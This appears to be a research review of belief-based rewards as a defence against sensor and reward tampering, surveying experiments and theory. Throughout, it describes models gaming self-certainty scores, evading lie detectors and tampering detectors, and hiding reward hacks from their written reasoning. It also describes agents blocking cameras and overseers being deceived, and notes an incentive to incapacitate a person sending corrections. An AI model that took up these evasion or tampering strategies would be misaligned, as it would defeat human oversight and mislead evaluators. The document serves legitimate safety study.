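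In one of their tests, a frozen copy of the original model computed the self-certainty. After about 100 updates, the model in training learned to add a second problem, which it had already solved, to the end of its answer. Its answers became much longer and its accuracy collapsed. Training remained stable when the model scored itself with its current weights, which seems at first to count against freezing.

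The trick works because self-certainty is an average over everything the model writes. In the two-word example, 100 words at p = 0.9 score 0.51, and adding another 100 at p = 0.99 raises the average to 1.06. The copy's scoring never changed, but the model learned to produce outputs that the copy overrated, which freezing doesn't prevent. A scorer that changes along with the model may not keep rewarding the same trick. Stability doesn't guarantee that such a scorer still measures what it did at the start, though in this case the trained model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than the confidence of a model trained on correct answers did.

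Scoring with the current weights wasn't always enough either. Performance collapsed when Zhao and colleagues adjusted the weights directly to increase self-certainty, which brings in the second part of ∇J. It also collapsed when they rewarded low entropy, a related measure of confidence.

All of this is only analogous to a belief-based reward, because self-certainty isn't a belief about any particular fact.

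### Rewards for a change in belief

Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, rewarded a model for one particular belief, which they measured in the same network that they were training. The model played Twenty Questions, in which it has to find a secret word by asking yes-or-no questions, and a second language model answered. After each answer, they measured the probability b that the first model gave to the secret word. The reward for turn t was

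0.1 × max(log bₜ − log bₜ₋₁, 0),

plus a reward for winning, with penalties for repeating questions and for taking many turns.

Suppose there are 16 equally likely words. A question that splits them in half doubles the probability of the right one, whatever the answer, so log b rises by 0.69. A question that names a single word has a 1/16 chance of raising the probability from 1/16 to 1, and otherwise raises it only to 1/15, so log b rises by 0.23 on average. The reward therefore favours informative questions. The expected change is positive, rather than zero as it would be for a linear reward, because the designer looks only at the belief in the word she knows to be correct.

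A model with 1.7 billion parameters trained with the belief reward won 24.8 per cent of its games on words it hadn't seen in training, compared with 16.5 per cent for one trained without the reward. With 4 billion parameters, the figures were 33.7 and 24.4 per cent. The benefit carried over to other tasks, including a murder mystery in which the model questions a source of information to identify the culprit.

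A weight of 0.1 worked best, and training collapsed at 0.5 or more. Auzina and colleagues explain that the belief reward has no upper limit while the reward for winning does, so the weight has to keep the two on a similar scale. It is unclear from this explanation whether the network's beliefs went wrong in the collapsed runs or the large rewards made learning unstable.

Counting only increases also lets an agent earn reward repeatedly for regaining the same belief. A belief that falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and then recovers earns 0.69, before weighting, each time it recovers. If decreases counted too, they would cancel the increases, as in Parac and colleagues' reward. In practice, however, the version that counted decreases trained worse, because large negative rewards could outweigh the reward for winning. A version that used a slowly updated copy of the model also did worse, but it had the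 same problem with negative rewards, so the comparison is weak evidence about the value of a separate copy.

This experiment tests a reward computed from the current beliefs of the network in training, and the reward worked at a low weight, with the outcome of the game as a check. But the model was rewarded for finding out a fact, whereas the agent in the gridworld is supposed to change one. The designer also had to know the secret word. In the gridworld, a designer who always knew where the diamond was could reward its true position and wouldn't need the agent's beliefs.

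### Rewards read through probes

When the designer doesn't know the answer in every case, she can train a probe on the cases where she does and use its output as the reward in the rest. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) did this to reduce hallucinations, the false claims that a language model makes up. They had the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 write long factual answers. One pair of probes found the individual claims and estimated which were false. The model then had to keep, retract or correct each claim they flagged.

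A second pair of probes estimated the probability that a retraction or correction had resolved the error. Prasad and colleagues multiplied this probability by scores for legibility and relevance to get the reward. They had trained the probes on labels from a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web. While training the model, they ran the probes on the original Gemma's activations as it processed the new text, not on the activations of the model being trained.

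The complete system produced 58 per cent fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of these percentage points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place and 13 from its retractions and corrections. The other 35 came from inserting the corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. These figures include the effect of choosing the best of 32 attempts at each correction. The model made about 63 checkable claims per answer both before and after training, so the improvement didn't come from claiming less.

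Prasad and colleagues also checked whether training had damaged the link between the model's beliefs and the probes. They used the reward probes to pick the best corrections, reading first the original model's activations and then the trained model's. The success rates were essentially the same, so the link survived, at least for 360 training steps in which training gave no incentive to change it. Prasad and colleagues think further optimisation could plausibly make the model evade the probes instead of becoming more accurate.

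This is fairly direct evidence that a designer can train on a belief read from a frozen network. But the belief is about text the model has just written. The facts stay the same whatever the model does, and the frozen copy has all the information it needs. An agent with a camera could learn about its sensors after the freeze, and the experiment doesn't test that case.

Lie detectors have given more mixed results. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) built a collection of 65,000 questions, each with a truthful answer and one that contradicts information the model has been given. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and an executive asks the model that runs the app whether anything unusual has happened. Cundy and Gleave used 5 per cent of the data to train a probe on the activations of Llama 3.1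 8B to recognise the deceptive answers, then used the probe to help label the rest. A truthful answer scored 1, a detected lie −1 and an undetected lie 2.

If the detector catches a proportion p of lies, lying is worth 2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p on average, so honesty is better when the detector catches more than a third of them. This assumes that the trained model's lies are as easy to catch as the ones in the data. A lie that the detector always misses is still worth twice as much as the truth, so the incentive to deceive never disappears.

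Cundy and Gleave compared two training methods, DPO and GRPO. In DPO, the model learns from a fixed collection of answers. In GRPO, it writes its own answers and learns from their scores, so it can discover new ones. The reported detector results came from the original model's activations, but GRPO could still produce models that evaded the detector and deceived in more than 85 per cent of their answers. GRPO produced honest models if the detector caught enough lies, or if a strong enough penalty kept the model close to the original. With DPO, fewer than 25 per cent of answers were deceptive at realistic detection rates.

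The lie detector is an imperfect analogy for a belief-based reward, because it judges whether an answer is honest, not whether a goal has been achieved. It also influenced only the labels used to train a separate reward model. Still, a designer could run into the same difficulty with a diamond probe.

### A belief computed outside the network

A simulator can sometimes compute what an agent should believe, in which case the designer doesn't need to read the network. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used a reward based on beliefs computed this way to stop models from answering before they had enough evidence. In one task, a red cylinder is under one of four cups. The agent has lifted cups 1 and 3 without finding it, so cups 2 and 4 each have a probability of one half. A reward for correct answers would give the agent full credit for guessing cup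 4 if the guess happened to be right.

Sin and colleagues instead score each action by the logarithm of its probability under a reference planner that uses the exact belief. Lifting another cup scores about 0. Naming cup 4 scores −7.42, because the planner gives that action a probability of only 0.0006, and the score is the same whether or not the cylinder is there. An unnecessary extra step lowers the score very little, so the reward mainly discourages premature answers.

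Researchers used a signal read from a model's own beliefs to train three models that take images as well as text. They tested each on three sets of tasks, including puzzles and simulated kitchen tasks unlike those in training. Accuracy rose in all nine cases, by an average of 17.1 percentage points over the untrained models. Rewarding only the final answer with GRPO lowered accuracy by 1.0 point on average. A third method added a language model that knew the hidden answer and judged the beliefs the agent wrote down. This method raised accuracy by 7.9 points.

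Before each action, the agent also wrote a line listing the answers it still considered possible. When the evidence was insufficient and the line still listed several answers, the untrained models answered anyway between 3 and 68 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the tasks. After training, this happened at most 2.2 per cent of the time. The reward improved the agents' behaviour largely without improving their beliefs. The lines did not become consistently more accurate, and with the same amount of evidence, the trained agents' answers were no more likely to be right than before.

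This is the closest test so far of rewarding an agent according to a belief about a hidden state. The agent can't alter the belief by changing its own weights, because a separate program computes it from the agent's actions and observations. But every observation in these tasks is accurate, and the program has an exact model of which observation each hidden state would produce. If the agent could tape a picture inside a cup, the program would also need a correct model of how the picture changes the observations. Outside a simulator, a designer usually has no such program and has to rely on beliefs that a network has learned.

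### Written reports and the beliefs behind them

One way to obtain a belief-based reward is to have a model write down what it believes and reward the text. Sin and colleagues trained one of their models this way, rewarding only how well its written list matched the exact belief, but the model did not learn to act on what it wrote. Its accuracy on new games of the kind used in training was 24.6 per cent, practically the same as the 24.5 per cent of the untrained model that wrote the same kind of list. On the kitchen tasks, accuracy fell from 34.0 to 19.7 per cent.

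In October 2026, Google described a related failure in a training run that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. The model sometimes took shortcuts, called reward hacks, that scored well without doing the task as intended. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

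During the run, open mentions of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of shortcuts grew in line with those features, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the unmentioned ones increased from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the direct pressure caused the decline.

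Training put pressure on the model's written reasoning, which changed without the behaviour improving. In terms of the three things that training can change, the most likely explanation is that the model still represented its shortcuts as shortcuts but stopped writing about them. The published figures can't confirm this because they compare the model's text with its solutions and don't measure its internal beliefs. The run is therefore direct evidence of the risk in computing a belief-based reward from written reasoning, but only an analogy for computing one from internal beliefs.

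Removing direct pressure from the reasoning may not be enough to keep it informative. In small experiments, *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* found that penalising a model for mentioning something in its final answer could also remove it from the reasoning. Keeping the model close to its starting point helped for Cundy and Gleave, but it does not always help. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes models that were penalised for moving away from their starting point but still learned to take shortcuts while their reasoning described solving the problem properly.

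Gao and colleagues' readable belief states would face the same pressure if a designer rewarded the agent whenever its summary contained "the diamond is in the goal area". Their system rewards summaries that help later stages predict observations, which favours accuracy. Adding a reward for the diamond sentence would favour writing it whether or not it was true. To keep these two incentives separate, the designer would have to train the summariser on prediction alone and use the added reward to train only the part of the agent that acts.

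## Testing the design and comparing it with other defences

To test whether a belief-based reward stops an agent from tampering, a designer needs a sensor that the agent can corrupt and a record of true success that it can't alter. None of the training experiments had such a sensor. Researchers have built several environments that allow some form of tampering, mostly to study other defences.

### Environments with something to tamper with

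*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a garden where an agent has to water tomatoes, which dry out at random. The reward counts the tomatoes that look watered to the agent. One tile holds a bucket, and while the agent stands there, every tomato looks watered. A separate performance score, which the agent never receives, counts the tomatoes that really are watered. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms learned to use the bucket, earning a high reward but a low performance score.

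A belief-based reward should make the bucket unattractive. If a watered tomato had a 5 per cent chance of drying out at each step, the agent's belief that the tomato was still watered would fall to 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, after ten steps at the bucket, and the reward would fall with it. The agent needs a memory and a model of how tomatoes dry to form this belief.

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) removes the protected reward channel that most simulators have. Its agent collects apples in a 3D world and receives its reward through a pair of blocks in that world. The distance between the blocks encodes the reward. The agent corrupts the next reading if it moves one block, and every later reading as well if it moves the other. The simulator keeps the true return, the sum of the intended rewards, for evaluation only. It also measures corruption by comparing the reward written to the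 blocks with the reward the agent reads.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) includes a gridworld called Camera Dropbox, in which the agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designer wants only one box in the hole, so a camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole.

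This is a poor test of belief-based rewards because both boxes really go into the hole. An agent rewarded for the number of boxes it believes are in the hole would block the camera just as readily, and its belief would be correct. To prevent this, the designer would have to write the one-box limit into R(s).

Before running the tamper test in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) publicly registered the prediction that learning would collapse. The agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. It also gets an extra reward for satisfying four simulated needs, such as seeing a new view or picking something up. An automatic search had tuned these needs to help agents learn. In the tamper condition, one action sets all the needs to zero and rewards the agent as if it had satisfied them.

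Metoyer scored each run by its success rate averaged over training. The mean score was 0.829 without the reset action and 0.136 with it, and the number of runs that solved the task fell from 20 to 4 out of 20. In a separate set of runs, agents with no extra reward scored 0.286.

The agents gained very little from the reset. The extra reward can't exceed 0.64 per episode, and the agents earned 0.637 with the reset and 0.592 without it. An agent could have pressed the reset once, collected the 0.64 and then solved the task. Analysing the best policy would therefore not have predicted the collapse, which came from how the agents learned.

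The agents in this experiment are model-free, and their reward depends on internal needs that they can set directly, much as a memory edit would set a belief. Although these needs are not beliefs, the result is a warning about training a model-free agent on its own later beliefs.

### A protocol for belief-based rewards

No published experiment appears to have tested a belief-based reward in any of these environments. Kumar and colleagues hoped others would use REALab to test agents designed to avoid tampering, and they cited the 2019 paper that includes the belief-based design.

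In the taped-camera example, such a test should vary the reward, whether tape is available, and whether the agent's observation model is right about tape. An agent with the wrong model knows that tape makes a diamond appear in the picture, but interprets the picture as if the lens were clear. The table shows what an agent that maximises its expected reward would do if a push left the diamond in the goal area with probability 0.8 instead of 0.9 and the other numbers stayed the same.

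| Reward computed from | Tape available | Model of the taped camera | Best action | Expected reward | True success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | No | Right or wrong | Push | 0.77 | 0.8 |
| Observations | Yes | Right or wrong | Tape | 1 | 0.2 |
| Beliefs | No | Right or wrong | Push | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Beliefs | Yes | Right | Push | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Beliefs | Yes | Wrong | Tape | 0.83 | 0.2 |

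The fourth row checks that the implementation works as the formula predicts. The fifth row is more informative, because a designer who uses a learned model won't know in advance which kinds of tampering the model gets wrong. She can create this condition by leaving one kind of tampering out of the predictive model's training data. She should also vary the number of unfamiliar tricks available, since the optimiser's curse gets worse as that number grows. If she reads the belief with a probe, she should separately check what the agent's planner predicts, to tell a false belief from a faulty read-out.

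A test needs to measure more than how often an agent tampers. Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to tell deliberate tampering from a failure to keep the feedback mechanism working, so they recommend comparing the agent's corruption and true return with a baseline agent's. In Metoyer's test, the agents pressed the reset on 7.9 per cent of steps late in training. A policy that chose at random among the seven actions would have pressed it on 14.3 per cent, so little would have seemed wrong from the count alone.

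An agent with a belief-based reward may also cover its lens harmlessly when it no longer needs to see. The designer can test this by offering a reward of 0.01 for covering the lens. The agent should accept if it has nothing left to do, but refuse if it still has a second push and a second reward, because with these numbers a clear view raises its expected second reward from 0.8 to about 0.94.

The test should include many separately trained agents. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato and colleagues evaluated their REALab agents over 5,000 episodes, enough to measure a tampering rate of 6 per cent to within about one percentage point. But most of their results average only two training runs, and their standard agent's tampering rate varied by 20 percentage points across three runs. Metoyer's 20 runs per condition are a better example to follow.

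Further conditions could test the design's other weak points. A tile that edits the agent's memory would test for belief tampering, and retraining the predictive model halfway through would show whether the reward function still interprets the agent's beliefs correctly.

### Decoupled approval

Researchers have tested some rival defences in these environments. In decoupled approval, an overseer scores possible actions by how good she expects their consequences to be, and the agent learns to choose actions with high scores. The agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the overseer to score the other, called the query.

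Suppose the agent pushes the diamond half the time and tampers with the display of scores the other half. The overseer scores pushing 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 5 to the next score displayed. If the agent asked about the action it had just taken, it would see 5 for tampering and 1 for pushing, and training would favour tampering. With decoupled approval, half the scores for either action include the extra 5. Scores for pushing then average 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 and scores for tampering average 0 + 2.5 = 2.5, so training favours pushing.

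Uesato and colleagues prove that the expected update to the policy is then the same as if nobody had tampered. They tested the method on a REALab task with small apples worth 1 and a large apple worth 10 behind a door. The table shows the agents based on standard rewards and those trained by policy gradient, a method that makes high-scoring actions more likely.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
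|---|---|---|
| Standard reward, read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval for the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with decoupled approval tampered no more often than one with nothing to gain from tampering, but most of its improvement over the standard agent came from using approval at all. A second version of decoupled approval, based on Q-learning, tampered in 12 per cent of episodes, compared with 26 per cent for ordinary approval.

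Withholding suspicious rewards can fail if an agent learns to evade the tampering detector. The detector caught every episode of tampering by a standard agent that it had not seen before. But an agent trained against it learned to move the two blocks a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes.

The proof assumes that tampering shifts the scores of all queries by the same amount, which Uesato and colleagues consider too strong for many real settings. An action might raise only the scores of queries about itself. If tampering added 5 only to queries about tampering, and the agent tampered with probability p, those queries would score 5p on average. Pushing would score higher only while p was below 0.2, so training could keep tampering rare but could not reverse it once p rose above that level.

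The overseer also has to judge actions accurately, which is a problem if she relies on a camera that the agent can tamper with. If she sees a picture of a diamond in the goal area, she may score "leave it alone" above "push", and drawing the actions independently doesn't correct her mistake. The experiment avoided this problem by taking its approval scores from a network trained on the true rewards. If people gave the scores instead, they would also have to judge actions that the agent never carries out, and training took roughly 100 million steps in the environment.

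### Short-horizon optimisation with approval

In MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), the agent optimises only the reward for its next action, which includes an overseer's estimate of how useful that action will be later. It therefore has no incentive to set up a trick that would increase its reward later, even if the overseer would never notice the trick. Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval, while an ordinary agent also has an incentive to control all later states and rewards.

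In Camera Dropbox, a MONA agent pushed one box into the hole as intended. As Farquhar and colleagues lengthened the horizon, the agent began to block the camera. When they added noise to the overseer's estimates, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but even with a lot of noise they could find a horizon at which it performed well without blocking the camera.

MONA doesn't prevent tampering that takes a single step. In the taped-camera example, taping the lens earns an observation-based reward immediately, so a MONA agent would have the same reason to do it as any other agent. Uesato and colleagues' agents with ordinary approval also looked only one step ahead, and they still tampered. They gathered apples until their route took them next to a block, which they then picked up.

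The approval must also not depend on what happens after the action. Farquhar and colleagues showed this in a task where a language model rewrites a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality and then decides on the loan from the rewritten text. Nationality predicted the right answer in the data, and with ordinary training the model learned to hide clues to it in the tone of the rewritten text. The MONA model did not, but the hidden clues returned when the approval was calculated by having a frozen model make the decision and scoring the result. Approval based on the agent's belief after it has acted would have the same flaw, because that belief also depends on the outcome.

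MONA also discourages good strategies that would surprise the overseer, because she can't approve what she doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol. The move looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems.

It is not yet clear how well MONA works with approval from a learned model. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the exact approval scores with trained classifiers. The best run showed no camera-blocking, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent with exact approval in the original data. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and attributes the low success rate to too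 little training. The absence of camera-blocking is therefore weak evidence that learned approval prevents it, because an agent that has barely learned to push boxes has also had little chance to learn to block the camera.

### Protected sensors and human correction

The most direct defence is to put the sensor out of the agent's reach. Kumar and colleagues point out that most reinforcement learning already works this way. Simulators keep the reward separate from the simulated world, and laboratories often keep robots away from the computers that calculate their rewards. Isolation is harder when the task requires the agent to interact with the source of its feedback, as when an assistant talks to the person who rates it.

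Protection can hold even when other barriers fail, as it did for the graders' logs in OpenAI's July 2026 incident. But a separate sensor within the agent's reach makes tampering more attractive, because the agent can tamper with it without obscuring its own observations.

Independent checks can also be expensive. Kumar and colleagues imagine a trading firm run by an AI system that has altered how the firm's profit is calculated. The books might show assets of $1 million that would sell for $10. Regularly selling everything would expose the error, but at a high cost. A belief-based reward could make protecting even one sensor more useful, since a sensor that the agent can't corrupt gives it evidence about whether the others are right. This requires an observation model that correctly represents which sensor is reliable.

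If a designer can't protect the sensors, she can keep correcting the reward while the agent works. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) analyses an agent whose reward comes from a "reward predictor" that continues to learn from a person. Everitt and Hutter's 2019 paper on reward tampering superseded the 2018 report. Suppose the agent builds a delusion box and controls everything the predictor observes, but not the data the person sends. The person can still report that the situation is bad, and the predictor learns to stop rewarding it. The agent must then do something useful or find a new way to fool the predictor.

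This reduces the incentive to tamper but doesn't remove it. Suppose a fake earns the agent 1 per step for n steps until the correction arrives, and the agent then earns nothing for m steps while it looks for another fake. Tampering earns n/(n + m) per step on average. If honest work earns 0.5 per step, tampering is better whenever n is greater than m, which means the person takes longer to correct a fake than the agent takes to find the next one.

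She also has to keep control of the data. Everitt and Hutter imagine a city run by an AI system that learns residents' preferences from a web form, discovers that it can submit the form itself, and uses it to approve all its own actions. A predictor that learns slowly is harder to mislead with false data, but it responds more slowly to genuine corrections.

Everitt and Hutter consider having the agent score its plans with its current predictor, ignoring the data it expects to receive later. This removes its direct incentive to corrupt that data. But a TI-considering agent would then have a reason to stop the data from arriving, perhaps by incapacitating the person who sends it, so Everitt and Hutter recommend this method only for TI-ignoring agents. Their analysis is theoretical, with no experiment to measure how large the remaining incentive would be in practice.

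### Rewards based on a person's beliefs

A designer might hope to get the same protection by basing the reward on what a human evaluator believes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) often works roughly like this. People compare examples of an agent's behaviour, and the agent learns to behave in the ways they prefer. If they can't see everything the agent did, they judge by what they believe happened.

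In the taped-camera example, the agent knows about the tape, but the evaluator may not. Even if she thinks the agent uses tape half the time, seeing the picture raises her belief that there is a diamond from 0.2 to 0.32. She reaches the correct 0.2 only if she is sure that the lens is taped. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) confirms the general point that an evaluator who knew the agent's exact policy and the true dynamics, and reasoned perfectly, would judge the policy correctly on average. The paper calls this case unrealistic.

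Lang and colleagues also prove what goes wrong otherwise. For any policy, let J be its average true return and J_obs its average return as the evaluator judges it. The difference between them is

J_obs − J = (average overestimate) − (average underestimate).

Suppose training finds a policy that looks best to the evaluator but isn't truly best. Compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best to her, it has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so the left side of the equation is larger for it. It must therefore cause more overestimation, which Lang and colleagues call "deceptive inflation", or less underestimation, which they call "overjustification". In overjustification, the agent sacrifices real value to make its work look as good as it is. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting proving that last week's work was done and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

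In one example from Lang and colleagues, an agent installs software and can hide the error messages. When the log has no message about a program, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure. If she rarely suspects hiding, RLHF teaches the agent to hide its failures. The theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation. Lang and colleagues also leave out cases where the agent's actions directly affect the observations, such as when it gives a false report of its own results.

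One remedy is to model what the evaluator believes and interpret her feedback accordingly. In four small simulated cases, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while RLHF with a correct model of the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck, because the feedback didn't fully determine what the evaluator valued.

A simple case shows why feedback may not be enough. Suppose a real diamond and a glass copy look identical to the evaluator, and she always believes there is a 0.9 chance that what she sees is real. Her feedback reveals only the average value, 0.9 × (value of a diamond) + 0.1 × (value of a copy). If this average is 0.9, a diamond could be worth 1 and a copy 0, or a diamond 0 and a copy 9. Under the second interpretation, the agent should replace every diamond with glass.

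Lang and Forré (2025) develop the remedy further in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They use an earlier experiment in which evaluators watching a video thought a simulated robot hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the designer knew what the evaluators believed, she could treat their approval as approval of grasping. People don't form beliefs about every detail of a situation, so Lang and Forré model beliefs about a limited set of features, such as whether the hand is holding the ball.

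The paper proves that the feedback determines the evaluator's values if her beliefs across all the observations vary enough to separate the features. Nobody has a complete list of these features, so the paper suggests using the internal representations of large AI models to build a belief model broad enough to include them, but it doesn't test this. The proposal would also replace the problem of modelling a camera with that of modelling a person, whom the agent may be able to influence in many more ways.

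*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons et al., 2024) studies games in which a person and an AI assistant receive the same payoff but have different information, and proves that the best assistant must sometimes interfere with the person's observations. One possible reason is to learn her preferences from how she responds, but this reason disappears if she can tell the assistant what she wants. A test of an assistant should therefore measure whether interference harmed the person, as well as how often it happened.

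### What each defence covers

The table compares these defences with the belief-based design. It also includes planning with the current reward function and predictive model, which can be combined with a belief-based reward.

| Defence | Tampering it addresses | What it must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-based reward | Observation tampering | The agent's model is right about the effects of tampering, and the reward function reads the right belief |
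| Planning with the current reward function and model | Reward function tampering and belief tampering | The agent can score imagined futures with both held fixed, and its model predicts them accurately |
| Decoupled approval | Tampering with the approval signal | Tampering shifts all scores equally, and the overseer judges actions accurately |
| MONA | Tampering that takes several steps to pay off | The overseer can judge each step in advance, and her approval doesn't depend on the outcome |
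| Protected sensors | Tampering with the protected sensors | The agent never finds a way to reach them or mislead them |
| Tampering detector | Tampering that the detector recognises | Training doesn't lead the agent to a method that the detector misses |
| Continuing human correction | Observation tampering that a person notices | Corrections arrive faster than the agent finds new fakes, and the agent can't corrupt them |
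| Modelling the evaluator's beliefs | Misleading a human evaluator | The model of her beliefs is accurate, and her feedback is enough to determine what she values |
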